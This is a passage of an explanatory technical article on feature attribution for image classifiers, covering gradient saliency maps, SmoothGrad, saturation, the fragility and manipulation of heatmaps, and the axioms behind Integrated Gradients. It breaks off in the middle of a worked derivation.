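# Feature attribution for image classifiers: which pixels and parameters drive a prediction, and whether the explanations are faithful

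## What attribution asks of an image classifier

Feature attribution methods score the parts of an input by how much they matter to a machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, which assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. People want these scores because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) gives the example of training photographs in which most cows stand in grassy fields. A model trained on them may classify a cow in a desert as a camel. Testing the model on more cows in fields would not reveal the problem, but a heatmap that highlights the grass might, if it accurately shows what the model relies on. Researchers have argued for years about whether heatmaps are accurate in this sense, partly because "this pixel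 matters" has more than one meaning.

### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these models, has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in total. A classifier is a function that takes in those numbers and outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. It has many adjustable constants, called parameters, which are mostly weights that multiply other numbers. The training program sets the parameters by running the model on labelled images, measuring the error, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

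The function is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers, its activations, from the output of the layer before it. The standard design in the 2010s was the convolutional network, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of weights. A filter slides across the image, and at each position the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image contains the pattern that the weights represent. Each sum then goes through a rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero. An optional pooling step shrinks the result by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Later layers do the same to the activations of earlier ones and detect more complex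 patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found filters for corners in the second layer, dog faces in the fourth and whole keyboards in the fifth. The top layers are fully connected, meaning that every unit uses every activation in the layer below, and the last one outputs the class scores.

The other main design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches. In one common version the patches are 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196 of them. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The vectors then pass through layers of self-attention, in which each vector takes in a weighted mix of all the others. Each layer runs 12 or 16 of these mixing operations, called attention heads, in parallel. An extra vector,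 the class token, passes through the same layers, and the classification head at the end computes the class scores from it. Self-attention can link opposite corners of the picture in the first layer, while a convolution filter combines only neighbouring pixels. The paper's three model sizes range from 86 million to 632 million parameters.

Most classifiers finish with a softmax, which turns the class scores $S_1, \dots, S_C$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

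$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

It matters whether an attribution explains a class's score or its probability. Suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 0.88. If something in the picture lowers the second score to −2, the first class's probability rises to 0.98 although its score has not changed. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated artificial images that maximised a class's score rather than its probability, because an image can raise the probability just by lowering the other classes' scores. Most later work on attribution also starts from the score.

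### One score per feature

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines the task formally. For a model with class scores $S_1(x), \dots, S_C(x)$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ and a class $c$, an attribution is a list of $N$ numbers, $R^c(x) = (R^c_1, \dots, R^c_N)$, one for each feature. Positive numbers mark evidence for the class, and negative numbers mark evidence against it. The attribution depends on the model, the image and the class, so a photograph of a dog beside a cat has different attributions for "dog" and "cat".

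The definition leaves the user to decide what counts as a feature. The 224-by-224 picture can be divided into 150,528 colour values, 50,176 pixels, 196 patches, or perhaps a dozen regions that follow the outlines of objects. Combining the colour values into one score per pixel also requires a choice. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three magnitudes at each pixel, but adding them is another option. Single pixels are awkward units because, as Bacha and George point out, a pixel gets nearly all of its meaning from the pixels around it, whereas a word usually carries some meaning alone. The choice of unit can also change which parts of the image appear important. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of one image with grey squares of several sizes and mapped how the output changed, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the bigger squares.

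### Three meanings of "this pixel matters"

The first two widely used methods for deep image classifiers appeared within weeks of each other in late 2013, and they measured different things. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. For a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the model's top prediction became "tennis ball". Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network, and displayed its magnitude as a saliency map. They reasoned that the weight on a pixel in a linear model measures the pixel's importance, and that near any given image a deep network can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are these derivatives.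 They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

The derivative, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, measures *sensitivity*: how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. The grey square measures a *removal effect*: how far the score falls when the pixel, or a block of pixels, is gone. "Gone" needs a definition, since a classifier always expects a full grid of numbers, so the user picks a baseline image $\bar{x}$ to stand for the absence of evidence (all black, say) and copies the pixel's value from there. The third meaning is a *share*. Here the user takes the whole difference between the score and the baseline's score and divides it among the pixels, so that

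$$\sum_i R^c_i = S_c(x) - S_c(\bar{x})$$

The name for this property is completeness.

An input's sensitivity and its contribution can rank inputs in opposite order, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. Two investments grow into a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$ after ten years. Someone who puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second ends up with 115,000. The next dollar should go into the second, because the sensitivities are 1.05 and 10. But most of the capital came from the first, which brought in 105,000 dollars against 10,000. The two rankings are easy to reconcile in a linear case like this one, because multiplying each sensitivity by the amount invested gives the contribution, which is also what would be lost if that investment had never been made.

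Classifiers are not linear, and for them multiplying by the input does not always help. Consider a "classifier" with two pixels and the score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The score rises with the evidence until it reaches 1, then stays there. The two pixels are like a dog's two ears, either of which is enough for "dog". Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, build the same behaviour from a single ReLU, so even a simple network can produce it. The baseline here is (0, 0), two black pixels.

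At the image (1, 1) the score is 1. The sum of the pixels is 2, well past the point where the function goes flat, so both derivatives are 0. Blackening one pixel gives $f(0, 1) = 1$, no change, and the same goes for the other. Yet blackening both gives 0, so between them the two pixels account for the entire score. Completeness requires shares that add up to 1, and because the function treats the two pixels identically, the natural division is one half each. (Completeness alone would also permit 0.9 and 0.1.)

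The conflict disappears for the dimmer image (0.2, 0.2). The score is 0.4 and both derivatives are 1, so multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0.2. Blackening one pixel lowers the score by 0.2, and dividing the score equally between the two pixels also gives 0.2 each.

| | Image (1, 1) | Image (0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative for each pixel | 0 | 1 |
| Derivative times input | 0 | 0.2 |
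| Loss from removing one pixel | 0 | 0.2 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 0.4 |
| Equal share | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The flat part is different. Everywhere between black and (0.2, 0.2), the function is a plain sum. Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this for five methods, including single-feature removal and the derivative times the input. The methods' scores correctly add up to the effect of removing any set of features if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, because one number per feature is too little to record how features interact. When the model meets that condition, all five methods give the same scores.

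The derivative can miss a pixel's contribution when the output saturates, even with only one pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives an example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as one input grows and then goes flat. On the flat part the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit. Removing the input would reveal its contribution, unless a second pixel could stand in for it.

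A similar problem seems to occur in real networks. Ancona and colleagues took a small network for handwritten digits and deleted pixels from an image of a zero, following the order given by each of two methods. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by one-at-a-time removal changed the score faster at first. After about 20 deletions, the order given by Integrated Gradients, a method that divides the score against a baseline, had the larger effect. They explain that where many white pixels lie together, each one alone has little effect. This is the same mechanism as in the two-ear problem, though the evidence comes from one image.

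The choice of baseline also affects the attribution. If mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5), replaces black as the baseline in the two-pixel example, $f$ at the baseline is already 1. There is then no difference to divide, and the natural shares at (1, 1) drop from one half to zero, even though the model and the image are unchanged. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this sort. It also cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may be error, but some is to be expected because the methods measure different quantities.

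### The same questions about parameters

The definition also allows scores for things other than pixels. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) expresses attribution as one function that can score input features, training examples or a model's internal components. It reports that perturbation, gradients and linear approximation are used for all three. A component is a group of parameters treated as a unit, such as a filter or an attention head.

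All three meanings also apply to parameters. The sensitivity of a weight $\theta_k$ is $\partial S_c / \partial \theta_k$. The removal effect of a filter is the change in the score after an ablation, which means overwriting the filter's weights, usually with zeros, and running the image again. A component's share is its portion of the difference between the network's score and the score with all the components set to zero. The same trap exists for parameters too. With weights, the two-pixel model becomes $f = \min(1,\; \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2)$. When both weights and both pixels equal 1, the derivative for each weight is 0 and zeroing either weight changes nothing, but zeroing both reduces the output to 0. Testing the weights one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that the model needs neither.

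A pixel value belongs to one image, but the model applies the same filters to every image, so a filter that is inactive on one photograph may be essential for the next. Parameter scores are therefore computed either for one image or as an average over many.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

People tend to judge a heatmap by looking at it, which is a poor test because it conflates two qualities. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *faithfulness*, how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from *plausibility*, how convincing people find the explanation. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. A heatmap for "dog" that highlights the dog's face is plausible whether or not the network used the face to make its prediction.

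Jacovi and Goldberg argue against having people judge explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it. A person's approval can therefore only mean that the map fits their own expectations. Ancona and colleagues had similarly complained that inspecting heatmaps by eye favours methods that match what people hope to see, possibly over methods that better reflect the network's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to evaluating explanations against correct labels. A good explanation of a wrong prediction should show what caused the error, but an evaluation that rewards maps for covering the true object would give it a lower score. They worry most about a courtroom judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and who mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for how the program actually reached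 its prediction.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau built a clear example of the failure in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024). They trained a modified version of VGG16, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed at zero all the weights from the bottom nine rows of the last convolutional layer's 14-by-14 activation maps. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels in each image, 24% of its area, could not affect the class scores. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five answers 87.0% of the time.

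Then they ran Grad-CAM, one of the most popular heatmap methods, and it highlighted pixels in the dead strip. Grad-CAM multiplies each activation map of a convolutional layer by a weight and adds up the results. Each map has only one weight, an average over all positions, so a filter that gets a high weight for what it detects at the top of the picture also produces highlights wherever else it is active, even where nothing downstream uses its output. To measure the effect, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made test images with two objects of the same class, one in view of the network and one in the strip. The second object is unimportant under all three meanings of importance, which often differ: the derivative at its pixels is zero, removing them changes nothing, and no sensible division would give them a share. A person would probably still find a highlight there convincing.

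Such clean cases are rare, since one seldom knows in advance which pixels a network cannot use. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation of a complex model will be perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They call for grading faithfulness by degree instead of judging an explanation either faithful or unfaithful. How to measure the degree is unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that each depend on different assumptions. For heatmaps, one of those assumptions is what "importance" means. At the image (1, 1), a map of zeros reports sensitivity perfectly, but it would fail a test that deletes both pixels and measures the change in the score.

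## Gradient maps and how sensitive the score is to each pixel

A gradient map measures only sensitivity, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. The linear approximation behind it is a first-order Taylor expansion. If $\delta$ is a small change to the pixels of an image $x$, then

$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

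Simonyan and colleagues interpret the brightest pixels on the map, those with the largest $|w_i|$, as the ones that need to change the least to affect the score the most.

To find the $w_i$, software applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, starting from the class score. At a convolutional or fully connected layer, it multiplies the derivative by the layer's weights. At a ReLU, it keeps the derivative if the unit was active and replaces it with zero if not. At a max-pooling step, it passes the derivative only to the position that held the largest activation. The approximation is exact as long as $\delta$ is too small to switch any ReLU or change the winner of any pooling step, because the network is then a chain of fixed linear operations. For larger changes, it may not be exact. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes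 gradients as the response to infinitesimal changes in the input. People who look at heatmaps tend to want to know the effect of larger changes, such as removing the dog's ear, which would alter hundreds of pixels by large amounts.

The sign of a derivative is also easy to misread. A positive $w_i$ means that brightening the pixel would raise the score, not that the pixel is evidence for the class. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a ball. A white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though both are good evidence of a ball. They found that the magnitudes of the derivatives gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, while the sign was useful for handwritten digits that are always white. They also capped values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels with huge derivatives can otherwise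 leave the rest of the map almost black.

### Saturation and noise

The two-ear classifier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, has a blank gradient map at the image (1, 1) because its score has already levelled off there. This is called saturation. The image with the most evidence gets a blank map, even though the dimmer image (0.2, 0.2) does not. Integrated Gradients averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the image, so it includes the slope from before the score levelled off.

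Gradient maps of real photographs also look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background. To investigate this, Smilkov and colleagues gradually added a pattern of noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. Even at full strength, the noise (standard deviation 0.01) was too faint for a person to see. All three derivatives changed a lot relative to the largest derivative in the image, even though the network classified every version correctly.

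ReLUs make this possible because the derivative jumps whenever one of them switches, and ordinary training does not push the slopes on either side of the jump to be similar. In the two-ear classifier, going from (0.49, 0.49) to (0.51, 0.51) raises the score only from 0.98 to 1, but both derivatives drop from 1 to 0. A deep network has a vast number of these switching points. Wang and colleagues describe another hypothesis, from Kim and colleagues, that irrelevant features still activate some ReLUs and so have non-zero derivatives. Smilkov and colleagues also allow that the specks could be faithful, since the network may rely on pixels that look random to us.

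### Averaging over noisy copies

Smilkov and colleagues took the view that a local average is more meaningful than the derivative at one point. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

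*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* (2017) recommends noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups SmoothGrad with NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the image and the weights.

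It is tempting to think of SmoothGrad as a cleaner estimate of the gradient, but it estimates a different quantity. The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\left[S_c(x + \varepsilon)\right]$$

As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's result approaches the exact gradient of a blurred classifier, whose score for an image is the original classifier's average score over noisy versions of that image. SmoothGrad therefore measures how sensitive this average score is to each pixel, rather than the score at the original image alone.

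SmoothGrad can compensate for mild saturation. At the image (0.6, 0.6), the two-ear classifier is flat, so the derivatives are zero. With $\sigma = 0.2$, about 24% of the noisy copies have pixels summing to less than 1, where the derivative is 1, so SmoothGrad gives each pixel 0.24. At (1, 1), only about 2 copies in 10,000 have a sum that low, so the map stays nearly blank.

The noisy copies also differ from the clean photographs the network was trained on. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise pushes some pixels outside the range of values an image can have, and estimates the resulting error in SmoothGrad's maps at up to 12.6%.

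The evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are better is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and judged the maps more coherent than plain gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They acknowledged having no ground truth. A method could do well by this standard just by removing specks that the network actually uses.

### Adding one function to every class score

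Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection, which concerns the class score itself. Take any function $g$ of the image and add it to the score of every class. The probabilities stay the same, because the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k + g)} = \frac{e^{g}\exp S_c}{e^{g}\sum_k \exp S_k} = P_c$$

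But the gradient for each class changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$. Suppose a toy classifier has the scores $S_{\text{dog}} = 2a$ and $S_{\text{cat}} = 2b$, where $a$ is a pixel on the dog and $b$ a pixel on the cat, and let $s$ be a pixel in the sky. The derivatives for "dog" with respect to $(a, b, s)$ are $(2, 0, 0)$. Adding $g = 10s$ to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image, but the derivatives become $(2, 0, 10)$ for "dog" and $(0, 2, 10)$ for "cat", so both maps highlight the sky.

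Training does little to exclude such a $g$, since the standard loss depends only on the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a class score and its gradient are meaningless on their own, and advise practitioners to avoid maps based on them. The argument also applies to removal effects measured on the class score, so they recommend running deletion tests on probabilities or accuracy.

If $g$ could be anything, we still need to explain why the gradient maps of real networks highlight objects. Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into bounding boxes with a simple colour-segmentation step and entered them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, even though their network had never been trained on object locations.

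Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the scores also act as a model of what images look like. Up to a constant, one can read $\exp S_c(x)$ as a probability density over images of class $c$, and then $\nabla S_c$ points towards images that are more typical of the class. If this implicit density resembles the real one, the maps will follow objects, whether or not the classifier uses them to tell the classes apart.

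To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. An extra training term pulled the implicit density towards the data in one version and pushed it away in another. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest with the image's mean value, and measured how much accuracy the network kept. The version with the better density did best and the one with the worse density did worst, although the worse-density version was the more accurate classifier of the two (74.9% against 72.2%). Ordinary training gave 78.0%.

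A second experiment used each version's gradients to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. Gradients from the version with the better density predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than that network's own gradients did. This would be odd if a gradient map mainly described the network it came from. The result fits the density hypothesis, but those gradients might also have predicted better because they give a less noisy map of features that both networks share.

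The obvious reply to the softmax argument is to differentiate something in which $g$ cancels. The difference between two class scores will do: in the toy example, the derivatives of $S_{\text{dog}} - S_{\text{cat}}$ are $(2, -2, 0)$ with or without the added $g$. So will the log-probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, adding $g$ contributes $\nabla g - \nabla g = 0$.

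The score difference and the log-probability both fully answer the softmax objection, but each has a drawback. A score difference requires choosing a second class, and "why dog rather than cat" may have a different answer from "why dog rather than wolf". The log-probability doesn't require that choice, but its gradient shrinks as the classifier grows confident. With two classes, this gradient equals the gradient of the score difference multiplied by $1 - P_c$. In the toy example, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the dog pixel is 1 when the scores are equal, 0.24 when "dog" leads by 2, and 0.04 when it leads by 4. Rescaling the map restores its brightness, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random noise left over from training can drown out derivatives this small.

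Neither choice makes derivatives trustworthy in general. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. Unlike the softmax shift, the ripple is part of the loss and the gradient measures it correctly, but it doesn't affect anything a user would care about. Averaging over noise, as SmoothGrad does, would remove the ripple but not a smooth $g$, so the two repairs are worth combining.

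*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) raises an objection that still applies when one uses score differences. Real photographs occupy only a thin sheet (a manifold) among all possible pixel grids, most of which look like static. The paper cites a theorem that one can extend a function from the sheet to the whole space while freely choosing its derivatives in directions that leave the sheet. Two classifiers could therefore agree exactly on every real photograph and still have very different gradient maps, because changing one pixel alone usually leaves the sheet. Whether this matters depends on what one wants to explain, since the off-sheet derivatives are facts about the network as a function on pixel grids but may have no connection to how it handles photographs.

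### When a small change to the image changes the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, measured how much attribution maps change after very small changes to the image. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly, and computed maps with plain gradients and with two methods that compare the image against a baseline, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They then altered each photograph imperceptibly, without changing the predicted class, and compared the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after.

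Random changes were enough to disturb the maps. Moving every pixel up or down at random by 8 (on the usual scale of 0 to 255) left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change, for all three methods. Changes optimised to disturb the map had a much larger effect, and in one case moved the highlights from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

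The 30% figure compares with an overlap of about 2% for two random sets of 1,000 pixels in an image of around 50,000. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise left the overall shape of the maps much the same, so the random-noise result mainly undermines claims about particular pixels. The optimised changes, however, undermine claims about regions.

Their explanation uses the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. When the image changes by $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the map never changes. In a non-linear model, small effects from many pixels can add up, and the largest possible change in the map grows with the number of pixels. This agrees with their finding that maps for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

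Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that one can choose the new map in advance. They gave a photograph of a dog the map from a photograph of a cat, and in another demonstration the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images each. No classification changed, and the median change in the network's output vector was around 0.001. They got similar results on three other architectures.

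Their account is geometric. Consider all the images that have the same class score as the original. They form a surface in pixel space, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface keeps the score constant, so for the gradient to swing round within a short distance, the surface has to bend sharply. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, they prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

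where $d$ is the distance between two images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem is about networks that use softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta x})$, a rounded version of the ReLU that approaches it as $\beta$ grows. A true ReLU network has flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite, so the bound gives no protection.

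Dombrowski and colleagues largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images by computing the maps on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, using a $\beta$ of about 1. For a network with a single ReLU unit, they proved that this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution. The softplus method takes one pass, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. As with SmoothGrad, the map belongs to a smoother network than the one making the predictions.

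Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the maps are still correct. Each one gives the network's sensitivity at its own image, and that sensitivity changed when the image was altered. In the two-ear classifier, any map that stayed the same between (0.49, 0.49) and (0.51, 0.51) would misstate the derivative at one of them. The results are a problem for a doctor who reads the map as a lasting fact about the scan, because it describes only one exact grid of pixel values.

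### When someone retrains the model

A model's owner can also alter the maps by changing the network rather than the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo and colleagues continued training existing networks to change their maps while preserving their predictions. One variant, "location fooling", moved the highlights in Grad-CAM maps. A company under audit could use such a method to show a regulator maps that don't highlight an embarrassing feature the model uses.

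Retraining could also have changed the network's reasoning, in which case the new maps could be accurate. Heo and colleagues used a pixel-deletion measure to check for this. The reasoning need not change, because adding the same $g$ to every score alters gradient maps but leaves each probability unchanged. Heo and colleagues also manipulated a network's maps while training it to resist deliberately misleading images. Its accuracy on both ordinary and misleading images held steady throughout, so robustness to altered inputs is not evidence that a network's owner left its maps alone.

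### Training for stable maps

If sharp curvature makes maps unstable, one could train networks to have less of it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied adversarial training, which searches for the small change to each image that most increases the error, then trains the network on the changed image. Earlier work had found that networks trained this way have cleaner gradient maps. Bhusal and colleagues also tried adding a smoothing block after the network's first block of layers. The smoothing block blurs each activation map slightly, mixes the results, and adds them back to the original activations.

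They measured how concentrated each map was (the Gini index, where 1 means that a single pixel has all the credit) and two kinds of stability. Input-side stability is the similarity between maps before and after adding random noise to the image. The output-side measure takes the relative change in the map and divides it by the change in the class scores, so lower is better. They also ran ROAD, a deletion test of faithfulness in which higher is better. The results for plain gradient maps were:

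| Data and training | Accuracy | Concentration | Output-side instability | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
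| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and more stable when the input was noisy, and smoothing improved this input-side stability further. Adversarial training also made output-side stability worse. Smoothing recovered only part of that loss, and almost none of it on CIFAR-10, although Bhusal and colleagues present smoothing as repairing the trade-off. Part of the loss may come from how output-side stability is measured, which is the change in the map divided by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the class scores change less when the image does, so the ratio rises even if the map is no more erratic than before.

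A map can be stable without being faithful. For example, a map that always highlights the centre of the picture is perfectly stable but has nothing to do with the network. The deletion scores are modest evidence that the stable maps are more faithful. Smoothing raised the score from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, though the differences were much smaller elsewhere. However, these scores come from different networks, and Srinivas and Fleuret note that such comparisons mix up how well a map identifies the relevant pixels with how well the network copes with damaged images.

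An adversarially trained classifier is a different model from one trained normally, and in these experiments it was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate. Its map may describe it well without explaining the more accurate model that someone would prefer to deploy. Bhusal and colleagues tested only convolutional networks on fairly small datasets, so it is unclear whether the same training helps with transformers.

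Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the maps gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training, and 3.33 for the smoothed version. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version's map the most comprehensible, one of them because it "better matches the object". The participants could not check whether the maps reflected how the network made its decision, so these ratings are evidence only of plausibility.

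## Dividing the score among pixels against a baseline

A gradient map shows how fast the score for "dog" changes with each pixel, but not how much of the score the dog's ear accounts for. Measuring that requires dividing the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score among the pixels. Completeness, the requirement that the pixels' shares add up to this difference, leaves many possible divisions on its own because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it is a single equation with one unknown per feature.

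Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They looked for an experiment that would identify the best way to divide the score, but every test they could think of confused bad attributions with flaws in the network or with the effects of test images unlike anything in the training data. So they started from axioms, properties that any sensible division should have.

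### Five axioms

Write $f$ for the class score, $x$ for the photograph, $\bar{x}$ for the baseline and $R_i(f)$ for the share of pixel $i$.

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, $\sum_i R_i(f) = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares, $R_i(af + bg) = a R_i(f) + b R_i(g)$.
- Symmetry: if swapping pixels $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $\bar{x}_i = \bar{x}_j$, then $R_i(f) = R_j(f)$.
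- Dummy: if $f$ does not depend on pixel $i$, then $R_i(f) = 0$.
- Implementation invariance: if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every image $z$, then $R_i(f) = R_i(g)$, however differently the two networks compute the score.

Dummy covers only pixels that the network ignores in every image, such as the dead strip that Grad-CAM highlighted, and not pixels that are irrelevant in just one photograph. Implementation invariance matters because training can end at different weights that compute the same function, and the heatmap shouldn't depend on which weights those are.

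### Integrated Gradients

Imagine fading the photograph in from the baseline. At time $t$, between 0 and 1, the image is $\gamma(t) = \bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})$. For any smooth path from the baseline to the photograph, the change in $f$ equals a line integral of its gradient, which splits into one term per pixel:

$$f(x) - f(\bar{x}) = \int_\gamma \nabla f \cdot dz = \sum_i \int_\gamma \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\, dz_i$$

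The right-hand side is already a division of the score. On the straight path each pixel moves at a constant rate, $dz_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,dt$, so the term for pixel $i$ becomes its Integrated Gradients attribution:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

Completeness follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus:

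$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\, dt = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt} f(\gamma(t))\, dt$$
$$= f(\gamma(1)) - f(\gamma(0)) = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$$

The other axioms are easy to check. Derivatives and integrals are linear, an unused pixel has a derivative of zero everywhere, and derivatives depend on the function rather than on how the network computes it. Symmetric pixels with equal values stay equal throughout the fade, so their derivatives are equal too.

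In the two-ear classifier, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, both derivatives are 1 during the first half of the fade from black and zero during the second half. Each pixel therefore gets a score of one half, whereas the plain gradient at (1, 1) gives each pixel zero.

A less symmetric function will be useful below. Let $f = x_1 x_2^2$, with the photograph at (1, 1) and a black baseline at (0, 0). Both pixels equal $t$ during the fade, so the derivatives are $x_2^2 = t^2$ and $2x_1x_2 = 2t^2$, and

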